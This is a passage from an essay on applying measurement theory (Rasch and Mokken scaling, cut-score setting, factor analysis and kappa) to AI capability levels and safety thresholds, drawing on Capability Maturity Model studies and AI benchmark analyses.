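If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 0.50. It rises to 0.73 when ability is one unit higher and 0.88 when ability is two units higher. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, whatever the system's starting ability. Many psychometricians therefore treat Rasch units as an interval scale, although Michell's objection to relying on a good fit applies here too.

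In the Rasch model, a criterion that is harder than another for one system is harder for all of them. A level scheme needs this property, but real criteria may lack it. Many other item response models also give each criterion a discrimination, a number that multiplies the gap between the system's ability and the criterion's difficulty. When discrimination is high, the chance of success rises steeply with ability.

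Suppose criterion X has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, while Y has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 3. A weak system with an ability of −1 has a 27 per cent chance of meeting X and a 1 per cent chance of meeting Y. A strong system with an ability of 2 has an 88 per cent chance of meeting X and a 99 per cent chance of meeting Y. Because Y is harder for the weak system and easier for the strong one, neither criterion clearly belongs at the higher level.

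Unlike a count of passes, item response models put systems and criteria on the same scale and give each estimate a standard error, which is the typical size of the error in that estimate. The common scale allows researchers to compare systems that took different tests, as long as the tests shared some questions.

Data can also contradict these models. A common check called infit compares how erratic the answers are with how erratic the model predicts they will be. A value of 1 means the two match. EUROCONTROL, which runs a language test for air traffic staff, reports an average infit of 0.98, well within 0.7 to 1.3, the stricter of two accepted ranges. It had usable results from 2,082 candidates for one version of the test alone.

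Grades within a single criterion need checking too. In *Construction and Validation of an Instrument for Measuring Programming Skill*, Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå explain that an answer worth 2 points must meet the requirements for 0, 1 and 2 points and fail those for 3 or more. An analyst can estimate the threshold of ability at which each grade becomes more likely than the one below it. If these thresholds are out of order, some middle grade is never the most likely result at any level of ability. In an example from Rasch Measurement Transactions (2004), a scale that included a question about bathing had one or two thresholds out of order on some questions and none on others. The Levels of AGI would have this fault if systems tended to jump from Emerging to Expert and Competent was never the most likely grade.

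### Mokken scaling

The Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken developed a method for researchers who want to claim only an order. He kept the assumption that greater ability never lowers the chance of meeting a criterion, but dropped Rasch's formula for how that chance rises with ability. In a stricter version of his method, criteria must also have the same order of difficulty for everyone. The resulting scores are ordinal, which is all that most level schemes need.

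Mokken's main statistic, H, came from the psychologist Jane Loevinger and allows for chance. To calculate it, a researcher takes each pair of criteria and counts the systems that pass the harder one but fail the easier one. The ten systems in the table produce 5 of these reversals. The researcher then calculates how many reversals to expect if the criteria were unrelated. For example, four systems fail B and three pass D, so chance would give 4 × 3 / 10 = 1.2 reversals for that pair. The total for all six pairs is 7.2, so H is 1 − 5/7.2 = 0.31. By Mokken's rule of thumb, a scale needs an H of at least 0.3 and a strong scale at least 0.5, so these results only just qualify as a scale, despite their coefficient of 0.90.

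In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) draw on Loevinger's and Mokken's work to find faulty questions in AI benchmarks. For each pair of questions, they find the best rule for predicting the score on one from the score on the other, allowing only rules whose prediction never falls as the other score rises. They measure how much of the variation this rule explains, and add a minus sign if the two scores tend to move in opposite directions. A question's rating is the average of these values over all its pairs. A question with a low rating may have a wrong answer key, bad grading or ambiguous wording, or it may test a different skill from the other questions.

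On a set of high-school mathematics questions, the method ranked a randomly chosen faulty question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one 91 per cent of the time. The figures were 87 per cent for GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, and 86 per cent for five subjects from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ordinary correlations between questions did almost as well on all three, so most of the benefit seems to come from comparing questions with each other at all. The method assumes that a benchmark mainly measures one thing. If the benchmark measures several, the method can flag sound questions, so Hardy and colleagues recommend using it to decide which questions people should review first.

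### How examiners set a cut score

Even a perfect scale does not show where one level should end and the next begin. Exam boards usually ask a panel of experts to set the boundary. In the Angoff method, each expert imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. The expert's pass mark is the sum of these estimates. If they are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 for a five-question test, the pass mark is 3.1 out of 5. The board then averages the experts' pass marks, often after a discussion and a second round of estimates.

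In the bookmark method, the board uses item response estimates to order the questions from easiest to hardest. Each expert places a bookmark where a borderline candidate's chance of answering correctly would drop below a fixed figure, often two-thirds. The cut score is the ability that gives a candidate this chance on the bookmarked question. In the Rasch model, a two-thirds chance, or odds of 2 to 1, requires an ability 0.69 units above the question's difficulty. If the board used one-half instead and an expert left the bookmark in the same place, the cut score would be 0.69 units lower. Experts are supposed to move their bookmarks to compensate, but few people can judge probabilities that precisely.

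Both methods produce judgements, because the borderline candidate is imaginary and no experiment can show how much a newly qualified nurse ought to know. The right pass mark also depends on whether it is worse to pass a bad nurse or to fail a good one. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that even a perfect measurement can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold does not suit the context or the consequences of a wrong classification. But an exam board can at least examine its judgements by publishing how much the experts disagreed or asking a second panel to set the mark again.

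AI developers can apply some of this discipline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state which scores would indicate a dangerous ability and which would indicate its absence. They must also report whether they chose these ranges before or after the test. The strongest thresholds "rule in" or "rule out" the ability with high confidence. For example, a model that does badly on a very easy test probably lacks the ability. Scores between the two thresholds are inconclusive, much like Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.

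### Measurement error near a cut score

Suppose a model's estimated ability is 0.2 above the cut score and the standard error is 0.5, which puts the estimate 0.4 standard errors above the cut. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 34 per cent chance that the model's true ability is below the cut and that it belongs in the lower category. This calculation ignores other evidence. If nearly all similar models were far below the cut, the chance that this one belongs in the lower category would be higher.

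For 95 per cent confidence, the estimate would have to be about 0.8 above the cut, or the standard error would have to shrink to about 0.12. On a Rasch scale, 16 questions that the model has an even chance of answering correctly give a standard error of 0.5, but reducing it to 0.12 takes roughly 270 such questions. A question that the model has a 98 per cent chance of answering correctly provides less than a tenth as much information as one with even odds, so a test that models nearly always pass measures their ability imprecisely.

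A company that worries more about missing a danger than about adding an unnecessary safeguard should act before the estimate reaches the cut. With a standard error of 0.5, it can be 95 per cent confident that a model is below the cut only if the estimate is at least 0.8 below it. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds provide such a margin.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes a minimum reliability of 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may deploy a system. If that means 80 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between systems, a score's standard error is about 45 per cent of the standard deviation of the scores. Many systems near the cutoff would end up in the wrong category.

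The standard error covers only random error, and adding questions will not correct for a grader who is consistently too harsh. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared the scores that language models and people gave to school essays. On one set with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, the models failed many essays that a human rater had passed. These made up between 11 and 86 per cent of all the essays, depending on the model, with a median of 66 per cent. For another trained human, the figure was 4 per cent. On a different set of essays, correcting for each model's average severity using 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160.

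### Did the Capability Maturity Model have the right order?

Dekleva and Drehmer (1997) tested the order of the practices behind the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). In *Measuring Software Engineering Evolution*, they analysed answers about the software practices that the Software Engineering Institute used to rate organisations, and found that the answers fit the Rasch model.

Fusaro, El Emam and Smith describe the data behind the 1993 version in *The Internal Consistencies of the 1987 SEI Maturity Questionnaire*. Two groups of software maintainers, who had worked in information systems for an average of 15 years, answered yes-or-no questions about their own departments. One group of 40 people answered 25 questions, and the other group of 39 answered 56.

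Fusaro and colleagues measured the questionnaire's internal consistency, which is how far the answers to different questions rise and fall together. It was 0.84 for the shorter set, 0.92 for the longer one, and an estimated 0.94 for all 85 questions. They considered 0.9 the minimum for important decisions. Their calculation assumed that maturity is a single property, an assumption researchers can examine with factor analysis. But even perfect consistency would not support the order of the levels, because swapping the labels of levels 2 and 4 would not change it.

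The Rasch analysis did address the order, and the results contradicted the published levels. *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (El Emam and Goldenson, 1999) reports that the 1993 study concluded the original order was "arbitrary" and "unsupported" and proposed new levels based on how common each practice was. The table shows the original level of each of the 22 practices in the first five new levels.

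| New level | Originally level 2 | Originally level 3 | Originally level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Reviews of code and design moved from level 3 to the first new level, and formal estimates of a program's size moved from level 2 to the third new level.

The original levels of these 22 practices captured a real tendency, so "arbitrary" is too harsh a word for them. In 161 pairs, the two practices came from different original levels. The new order agrees with the old one in 102 of these pairs and reverses it in 24, and in the other 35 the two practices share a new level. Where the data separated two practices, then, the original order was right about four times in five. But the levels were far from a Guttman scale, and an organisation could easily have several level 3 practices while lacking a level 2 one,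 which would keep it at level 1.

The study has its own weaknesses. When only 40 people answer a question, the standard error of the practice's difficulty is at least 0.3, so some of the reversals may be due to chance. All the respondents worked in software maintenance, and the questionnaire was older than the full CMM. El Emam and Goldenson point out that the sample was not limited to successful organisations. The new order therefore shows which practices were common, but it is weak evidence of which ones an organisation should adopt first.

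Later data may not show whether a scale's order is correct, because organisations can learn the order from the scheme itself. El Emam and Goldenson mention an unpublished study that found strong signs that organisations followed the order in ISO/IEC 15504, an international standard for rating software processes. But those organisations had joined trials of the standard and were already inclined to follow it, and their assessors may have expected to see that order.

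### Deriving levels from data

Designers can also derive the levels from data. In *Inductive Design of Maturity Models*, Lahrmann, Marx and colleagues (2011) complained that designers often used an arbitrary method to derive maturity levels, and proposed using Rasch analysis instead. Mäkelä (2008) had already built Rasch scales of process maturity from a survey of 86 small and medium-sized software companies.

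In *Process management in hospitals* (2014), Cleven, Winter and colleagues derived five levels from data on 129 Swiss hospitals. At the first level, a hospital encourages its staff to think in terms of processes, and at the fifth it continually corrects and improves them. They concluded that general-purpose schemes did not suit hospitals, because those schemes put too much weight on information technology and automation, while the hospitals' problems were mainly cultural and structural. Deriving levels from data still requires some judgement, because a Rasch scale is continuous and somebody has to decide where to divide it.

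AI companies work in the opposite direction. They imagine how a model could contribute to severe harm, describe the ability it would need, and then look for tests of that ability.

Calibrating these levels would be difficult even if a company tried. There are few frontier models, and many are successive versions of the same model, so they provide much less independent evidence than thousands of exam candidates do. A Rasch analysis also cannot estimate the difficulty of a criterion that no system has met. It can show only that the criterion is harder than anything the tested systems can do, and companies deliberately write their highest thresholds to describe abilities no model has yet.

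Researchers could still look for systems that meet a higher threshold but not a lower one. For example, a specialised protein-design tool might be very useful to the expert teams in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons but useless to the people with basic training in its threshold for non-novel ones. It could then meet the apparently more advanced threshold without meeting the basic one.

### The evidence each claim needs

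Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the evidence needed depends on the claim. They first ask whether the claim concerns something directly observable, such as accuracy on a set of questions, or a construct, such as reasoning. They then ask how far the claim goes beyond what the test measured. Claims that go further need stronger evidence.

They use five kinds of validity. Content validity means that the test covers the relevant material, and external validity means that the result holds in other settings. A test has criterion validity if its scores predict the outcome of interest or agree with an accepted standard. It has construct validity if it measures the intended construct and little else. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the results. Applied to a biological weapons threshold, the framework gives roughly this list:

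| Claim | Most important evidence |
|---|---|
| The model answers virology questions as well as experts do | The questions cover the subject, and the result holds for new questions (content and external validity) |
| Novices with the model will do better in a laboratory | Scores on the questions predict success in a laboratory (criterion validity) |
| The model has the general ability that the threshold describes | Different tests of the ability agree, and they do not mainly measure something else, such as memory (construct validity) |
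| Companies should protect models at this level more strictly | The benefits of acting on the level outweigh its costs and side effects (consequential validity) |

Content and external validity matter for every claim on the list. Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, to show how the evidence needed depends on the claim. They judge that experts wrote its questions carefully enough to support a claim about answering similar questions. A claim about scientific questions in general would need evidence that GPQA scores match results on other exams, such as those in graduate programmes. A claim about general reasoning would also need evidence that the test does not mainly reward memorised facts.

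Both critics and defenders of level schemes can use the framework. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as one way to classify models by systemic risk, and they warn that this classification may become meaningless if the benchmarks do not measure that risk. But they also argue that an imperfect test still has value because it may support a narrower claim. For example, a company with good virology results but no laboratory trial can still accurately report its model's knowledge of virology.

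Some of the evidence that supports human exams does not apply to AI. A student who passes a practical virology course has usually worked in a laboratory, so a written exam can be a fair guide to their practical skill. The same score from a language model may mean something different. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that AI researchers can learn a lot from theories of validity in psychological testing but should not simply give models tests designed for people. It is still unclear how closely the workings of a language model resemble human thought.

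### Using levels before calibrating them

Policymakers often need categories before anyone can calibrate them. The CMM met such a need in defence procurement, and its levels also helped managers decide what to work on next. El Emam and Goldenson cite a survey of people whose organisations had undergone a CMM assessment, in which over 80 per cent said the model gave valuable direction about the order of improvements. In AI, a company may have to decide within weeks whether to release a model, and nobody should wait for a series of catastrophes to learn whether the thresholds are in the right place. Calibration can also depend on prior use. Dekleva and Drehmer could test the order of the CMM's practices only because the Software Engineering Institute had already published them.

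This is a good reason to act on uncalibrated levels, but it does not make them measurements. Managers in the survey liked having clear priorities, but they might have liked a different order just as much. El Emam and Goldenson advised organisations to treat the prescribed order as a suggestion, and cited an aerospace company whose business needs often required a different one.

A scheme can also stay popular when the evidence is against it. In 1973 Richard Nolan proposed that companies' computing departments develop in four stages, based on the budgets of three firms. The scheme entered the textbooks and later grew to six stages, but a 1984 review of the research found that most of its testable predictions had not held up.

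AI companies can make later calibration possible by recording how each model did on every criterion. An overall level is not enough, because it hides cases where a model met a harder criterion but failed an easier one.

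## Statistical studies: do levels track one ability or several?

Researchers can also use a record of each system's results on every criterion to check whether one number can summarize them. A single level loses little information if models that are better at biology are always better at hacking too, but if the two abilities vary separately, two models at the same level can pose very different dangers. Researchers usually study this with factor analysis, which psychologists developed after Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

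### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between test scores. A correlation of 1 means one score predicts the other exactly, and a correlation of 0 means it doesn't help predict the other.

Suppose many AI models take four tests, two in mathematics and two in programming. The correlation is 0.8 between tests in the same subject and 0.2 between tests in different subjects. If the variation in each test counts as 1, the total is 4. An analyst looks for the weighted sum of the four scores that accounts for the most variation. Here it is the plain sum, a kind of overall mark, which accounts for 2.2 of the 4 units, or 55 per cent. The next best sum, among those uncorrelated with the overall mark, is mathematics minus programming, which accounts for another 1.4. Two further sums account for 0.2 each. Statisticians call these sums principal components, and the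 amount each accounts for is its eigenvalue.

If the correlation between the subjects rises to 0.6, the overall mark accounts for 3 units, or 75 per cent, and mathematics minus programming for only 0.6. Some models are still relatively better at mathematics and others at programming, but models now differ mostly in their overall mark.

The analyst then decides how many components to keep. A common rule is to keep those with an eigenvalue above 1, since a component should account for at least as much variation as a single test does. A stricter method, parallel analysis, allows for the chance correlations that appear even in random numbers. The analyst generates many tables of random scores, each with as many models and tests as the real one, and keeps a component only if it is larger than its counterpart in, say, 95 per cent of them. In the second example, both methods would keep only the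 overall mark, although the tests cover two subjects. A finding of "one factor" therefore means that the analyst found no second factor large enough to keep, which does not prove that the tests measure only one thing.

A test's loading is, in the simplest case, its correlation with a component. Unlike principal component analysis, factor analysis in the strict sense first sets aside the variation peculiar to each test, including noise, and describes only the variation the tests share. Authors often use "variance explained" for both a share of the total variation and a share of this common variation, but the two figures are different.

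### Three dimensions in the Capability Maturity Model

The largest study of this kind on an older level scheme is Jung and Goldenson's *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model* (2002), which analysed 676 real CMM assessments of software organisations from January 2000 to April 2002. Assessors had marked each key process area as satisfied or not satisfied. Many assessments covered only the lower levels, so Jung and Goldenson ran four overlapping analyses.

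| Levels covered | Organisations | Key process areas | Dimensions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 676 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | 408 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 to 4 | 156 | 14 | 3 |
| 2 to 5 | 78 | 17 | 3 |

The areas at level 2 fell on one dimension, how an organisation runs its projects. Those at level 3 fell on a second, which concerns the organisation as a whole. Those at levels 4 and 5 shared a third, quantitative control of the process. The data therefore showed only three dimensions for the four levels above the lowest.

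Jung and Goldenson also calculated the internal consistency of each dimension with Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic. If N items have an average correlation of r, then

alpha = N × r / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

They calculated alpha separately for each dimension because it assumes that only one property is being measured, and every value was above the usual minimum of 0.9. But alpha would have been high even if they had ignored the dimensions. Their published loadings imply an average correlation of about 0.57 among all twelve areas at levels 2 and 3, which gives an alpha of 0.94.

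Alpha rises with the number of items, so it can be high even when a questionnaire mixes unrelated things. Suppose ten questions are about French and ten are about swimming, with a correlation of 0.8 between questions on the same subject and zero between subjects. The average correlation is then 0.38 and alpha is 0.92, but an employer choosing a translator or a lifeguard would still need the separate scores. Because a high alpha does not show that a scale measures one property, the high consistency that Fusaro and colleagues found in the 1987 questionnaire cannot justify giving an organisation a single maturity level.

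The three dimensions are weak evidence against a single ladder, because yes-or-no ratings can produce separate dimensions even when the ladder is perfect. Of the 408 organisations in the second analysis, 26 were at level 1, 94 at level 2 and 288 at level 3 or above. Suppose each had satisfied every area up to its level and none above it. Areas at the same level would correlate perfectly, but a level 2 area and a level 3 area would have a correlation of 0.40, because 94 organisations would pass the first and fail the second. The two largest eigenvalues would be 8.6 and 3.4, so the usual rule would give two dimensions. The real eigenvalues were 7.1 and 2.7. Psychometricians call such dimensions difficulty factors because they separate easy items from hard ones, and they need not reflect different properties.

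Levels 4 and 5 may have merged for a similar reason. Of the 78 organisations assessed on every level, 52 were at level 5 and just 8 at level 4, which left few organisations that could show a difference between the level 4 and level 5 areas. The sample provided even less evidence about level 2, where alpha was exactly 1 because the only organisation at level 1 had failed all five level 2 areas.

To tell whether levels track one ability or several, researchers need to count reversals, as Mokken did. A reversal is a case where a higher item is satisfied but a lower one is not. Jung and Goldenson recommended that others look for reversals among goals, and the earlier Rasch study of the CMM had found them among practices.

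### A large general factor in AI benchmarks

The researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Benchmark scores are usually percentages, so difficulty factors are less of a problem for AI models, although scores bunched near zero or 100 can still distort the results.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which tests models from many developers under the same conditions. On 6 July 2026 it listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Zhu kept the 421 with enough scores and chose twelve benchmarks, covering areas such as science questions, research physics, coding and instruction following. Four were "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work or multi-step tasks that require tools. The main results come from the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve.

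The first component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the total variation. Its eigenvalue was 9.53, while random data would rarely produce one above 1.79. The second component's eigenvalue was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor. By this test, the economic benchmarks did not measure a separate ability.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also kept one factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76. Their scores came from Artificial Analysis too, so the two studies are less independent than they appear.

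Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, maintains a different collection of benchmarks. It compared how they ranked models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, but still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

These are strong relationships by human standards. In tests of people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

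### How much of it is progress over time?

Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. AI models from different years may show the same effect. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so two benchmarks can rank models in the same order even if they measure unrelated abilities.

The size of the effect depends on how many generations of models a study includes. Suppose two scores share nothing except steady improvement over time. If that trend has a variance of 4 and each score has a variance of 1 around it, the correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. Among models released close together, the trend might have a variance of only 0.25, and the correlation would be 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, although nothing about the abilities has changed. Epoch AI warns of this problem in its own data, where one benchmark covers models from 2019 to 2025 and another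 covers only models released since December 2024.

Zhu adjusted for time by predicting each model's score from its release date and analysing the difference between the actual and predicted scores. In a three-factor solution, the adjustment lowered the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The estimate of this 14.9-point drop is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from a 32.7-point fall to a 5.3-point rise. When Zhu counted each base model only once, the adjustment lowered the share by 24.1 points, from 90.2 per cent. Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component's share of the total variation fell from 90 to 77 per cent.

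A large general factor therefore remains after adjusting for release date, and the adjustment may remove too much. Release date is a proxy for better data, better training methods and more computing power, all of which can improve a model's abilities. The adjusted scores show how good a model is for its age. A company choosing among this month's models needs to know that, but a regulator worried about what any model can now do needs a measure that includes progress over time.

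Model size, like date, can raise the correlation between scores on different tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) studied 4,395 models with public weights on 19 kinds of task from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, ranging from logic puzzles to recognising sarcasm. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Parallel analysis suggested five factors before this adjustment and six after it.

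In one of Kearns's models of the data, the largest factor accounted for 72 per cent of the common variation, and in another, which included size, 41 per cent. The second model also used a logistic transformation, which stretches the differences between scores near the top and bottom of the range. The transformation alone lowered the share to 41 per cent, so including size did not cause the fall. This result is easy to misread, and Zhu admits to having done so when setting a target of 15 points for the effect of release date.

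### Signs of further abilities

Zhu also hid the scores on one benchmark, predicted them from the remaining eleven, and checked the predictions on models left out of the calculation. A single average of the other scores predicted 77 per cent of the variation in the four economic benchmarks, while three factors predicted 81 per cent. The improvement was small but unlikely to be chance, and extra factors also helped to predict seven of the eight other benchmarks. The twelve benchmarks thus contain some information that a single average loses, even though parallel analysis found only one factor.

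This result depends on the prediction method. The extra factors helped when Zhu used linear methods, which predict a score from a weighted sum. With tree-based methods, which sort models into groups by a series of cut-offs, the single average did better on all four economic benchmarks. The linear methods were more accurate overall, which is a reason to give them more weight. But the data covered only 96 configurations, so the case for several factors remains modest.

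In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found that one component accounts for about half the variation in scores across a broad collection of benchmarks. A second component is borderline by parallel analysis. Models score high on it if they are relatively good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, so the component may reflect one company's priorities as much as a natural division between abilities.

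Haznitrama and colleagues found a possible exception to the general factor. They gave ten models an adaptation of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. Scores on the image version correlated only 0.09 with the models' average scores on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68, so this is at most weak evidence of an exception.

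### Did the general factor fall?

Krakauer argues that the general factor strengthened and then weakened as developers moved from making models larger to giving them reasoning methods and tools. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first component accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in scores up to February 2023, 92 per cent in the following year, 80 per cent in mid-2024 and 64 per cent from September 2024 to 2025.

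The last figure comes from four models, which is too few to support a trend. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a first component of about 60 per cent of the variance on average, because so few models leave few components to share it. A share of 64 per cent is therefore compatible with no general factor, and also with a strong one obscured by chance in this sample. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis cannot be done on this group, and found no second factor worth keeping in any group where it could be done.

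The earlier fall is better supported. With a fifth benchmark added, the share fell from 92 to 77 per cent between the two middle periods, each with seven models. Krakauer attributes this to real differences between developers' methods. Saturation is another possible cause. If nearly every model scores above 90 per cent on a benchmark, the remaining differences in scores contain a lot of noise, and the benchmark's correlations with others fall even if the underlying abilities still rise together.

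Krakauer also suggests that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, but the negative correlations behind this claim are about what arithmetic alone would produce. After subtracting the general component from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative and the average across all ten was −0.24. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on another. If the remainders vary equally on all five benchmarks, their average correlation has to be −0.25.

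In the exceptions, competition mathematics remained positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. Some abilities may be more closely related than others, but these correlations do not show that improving one ability makes another worse.

### Why the studies count different numbers of factors

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of first factor or component | Factors by parallel analysis |
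|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% of total variation | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variation | 1 |
| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 | 90% of total variation | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of common variation | 5 |

These results can all be correct. They differ partly because the studies use different rules for deciding how many factors to keep. Zhu found one factor in 96 configurations using parallel analysis, but four in the same configurations using another standard criterion, which rewards better fit and penalises complexity. Zhu also cites a study by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using rules that tend to keep more factors.

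Sample size also affects how many factors a study can detect. Accidental correlations between unrelated tests are typically about 0.10 with Zhu's 96 models but only 0.015 with Kearns's 4,395. Kearns could therefore detect small factors that would be indistinguishable from chance in Zhu's sample.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. An analyst who includes five tests of written knowledge and one of vision will probably find a large general factor, because most of the tests are similar. Adding four more vision tests could produce a second factor without any change in the models. Epoch AI's broader collection, which included computer use and video, gave a smaller first component than Zhu's, though Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

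Finally, the studies cover different ranges of models. The general factor looks larger when a sample runs from weak old models to strong new ones, or from very small models to very large ones. For these reasons, there is no single answer in the data to how many abilities AI models have. The useful question is whether one number leaves out anything important for a particular decision.

### What a general factor means for levels

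For rough comparisons, a single number loses little information. Zhu's single average predicted most of the variation in scores on benchmarks that were not used to calculate it. This supports ranking models by general capability and is the best statistical argument for broad levels. Epoch AI relies on the same pattern when it combines 39 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The general factor also lends some support to the EU's approach, which presumes systemic risk from the amount of computation used in training. In Kearns's data, a curve based on model size accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in the largest factor. Size is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

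A company can also use general capability scores to decide which models need expensive tests. Zhu's average predicted the economic scores with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. Suppose it predicted a dangerous ability equally well and the errors followed a normal distribution. A model predicted to be one standard deviation below the threshold would have about a 2 per cent chance of being above it, and a model predicted to be half a standard deviation below would have about a 15 per cent chance. The general score would then be accurate enough to set aside models far below the threshold, but not those near it.

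Even this calculation is probably too favourable, because dangerous abilities may be harder to predict than ordinary benchmark scores. None of these studies examined help with weapons, cyberattacks or sabotage separately. A developer could remove virology papers from a model's training data without changing its mathematical ability, or train a model intensively on finding software flaws. Either choice would make a dangerous ability weaker or stronger than the general score predicts. An AI company therefore cannot infer from a high or moderate general level whether a model has crossed a biological weapons threshold.

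The companies' schemes avoid much of this problem by setting separate thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and automated research, which is an advantage over using one overall danger level. But each area may itself involve several abilities. Helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, could involve planning, finding materials and solving problems in a laboratory. If models differ in which of these they do well, a single biology score can hide the weakness that would stop an attack or the strength that would make one possible. To show whether models differ in this way, testers would have to publish scores for each skill across many models.

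A general factor also describes differences between models, so it cannot show how any model compares with people. A task that every model fails adds nothing to the correlations, so including it does not make the general factor look weaker. Haznitrama and colleagues found that the best models matched or beat people on text versions of their tests but often did much worse with images. On a task of searching boxes for hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 with images and text. A single human percentile of the kind used in Levels of AGI would depend heavily on which version the testers chose.

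A general factor also does not show that abilities will keep rising together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities that would produce much the same past benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, a single ability underlies performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Zhu similarly notes that positive correlations are consistent with either one ability or several that improve together.

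The difference matters for safety rules meant to anticipate dangerous abilities. In the deep world, a rise in general capability would be a reasonable sign that dangerous abilities were rising too. In the contingent world, a company could focus on one area, and its model could cross a threshold there while its general score barely moved. Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI also notes that developers are paying for specialised training data in many industries, which would be less necessary if improvement in one area carried over easily to the others.

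More factor analyses of finished models are unlikely to settle whether levels track one ability or several, because developers usually change many things between releases. A better test would be to train copies of the same model on different skills and measure what else improves. If training in ordinary programming also raised scores in cyberattacks and laboratory planning, that would be direct evidence that the abilities are connected. If training improved only the targeted skill, companies would need to keep testing every dangerous ability separately, even if a single score had ranked their earlier models well.

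## Rating studies: do assessors assign the same level?

Two assessors might read the same evidence and assign different levels, whether a level reflects one ability or several. Researchers test for this by asking people to rate the same cases separately and comparing the results. Software engineers ran such trials in the 1990s, before an international standard for rating software processes took effect, and the results suggest what AI assessors could expect.

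### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two assessors each judge whether 100 AI systems are above or below a capability threshold.

| | Second assessor: below | Second assessor: above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: below | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| First assessor: above | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 systems, but most of those were easy. Two people who ignored the evidence and said "below" 88 and 87 per cent of the time would still agree on about 78 systems, because 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.7812. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic, kappa, that allows for this:

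kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means only as much agreement as chance would give, and a negative value means less than that. The low figure fits the results for the difficult systems. The assessors agreed on only 5 of the 20 systems that at least one of them put above the threshold.

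Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the assessors had agreed on 45 systems below the threshold and 40 above it, and split on the other 15 as before, raw agreement would still be 85 per cent but kappa would be 0.70. Kappa estimates are also imprecise in small samples. Even with 100 systems, the 95 per cent interval around 0.31 is roughly 0.05 to 0.58.

Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between levels 2 and 3 the same as one between levels 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. This makes sense for an ordered scale, but it tends to produce higher values and requires someone to choose the weights.

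### The SPICE trials

The international SPICE project produced ISO/IEC 15504, the standard for rating software processes. The standard resembles the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), but it gives each process, such as testing or project planning, its own level from 0 to 5.

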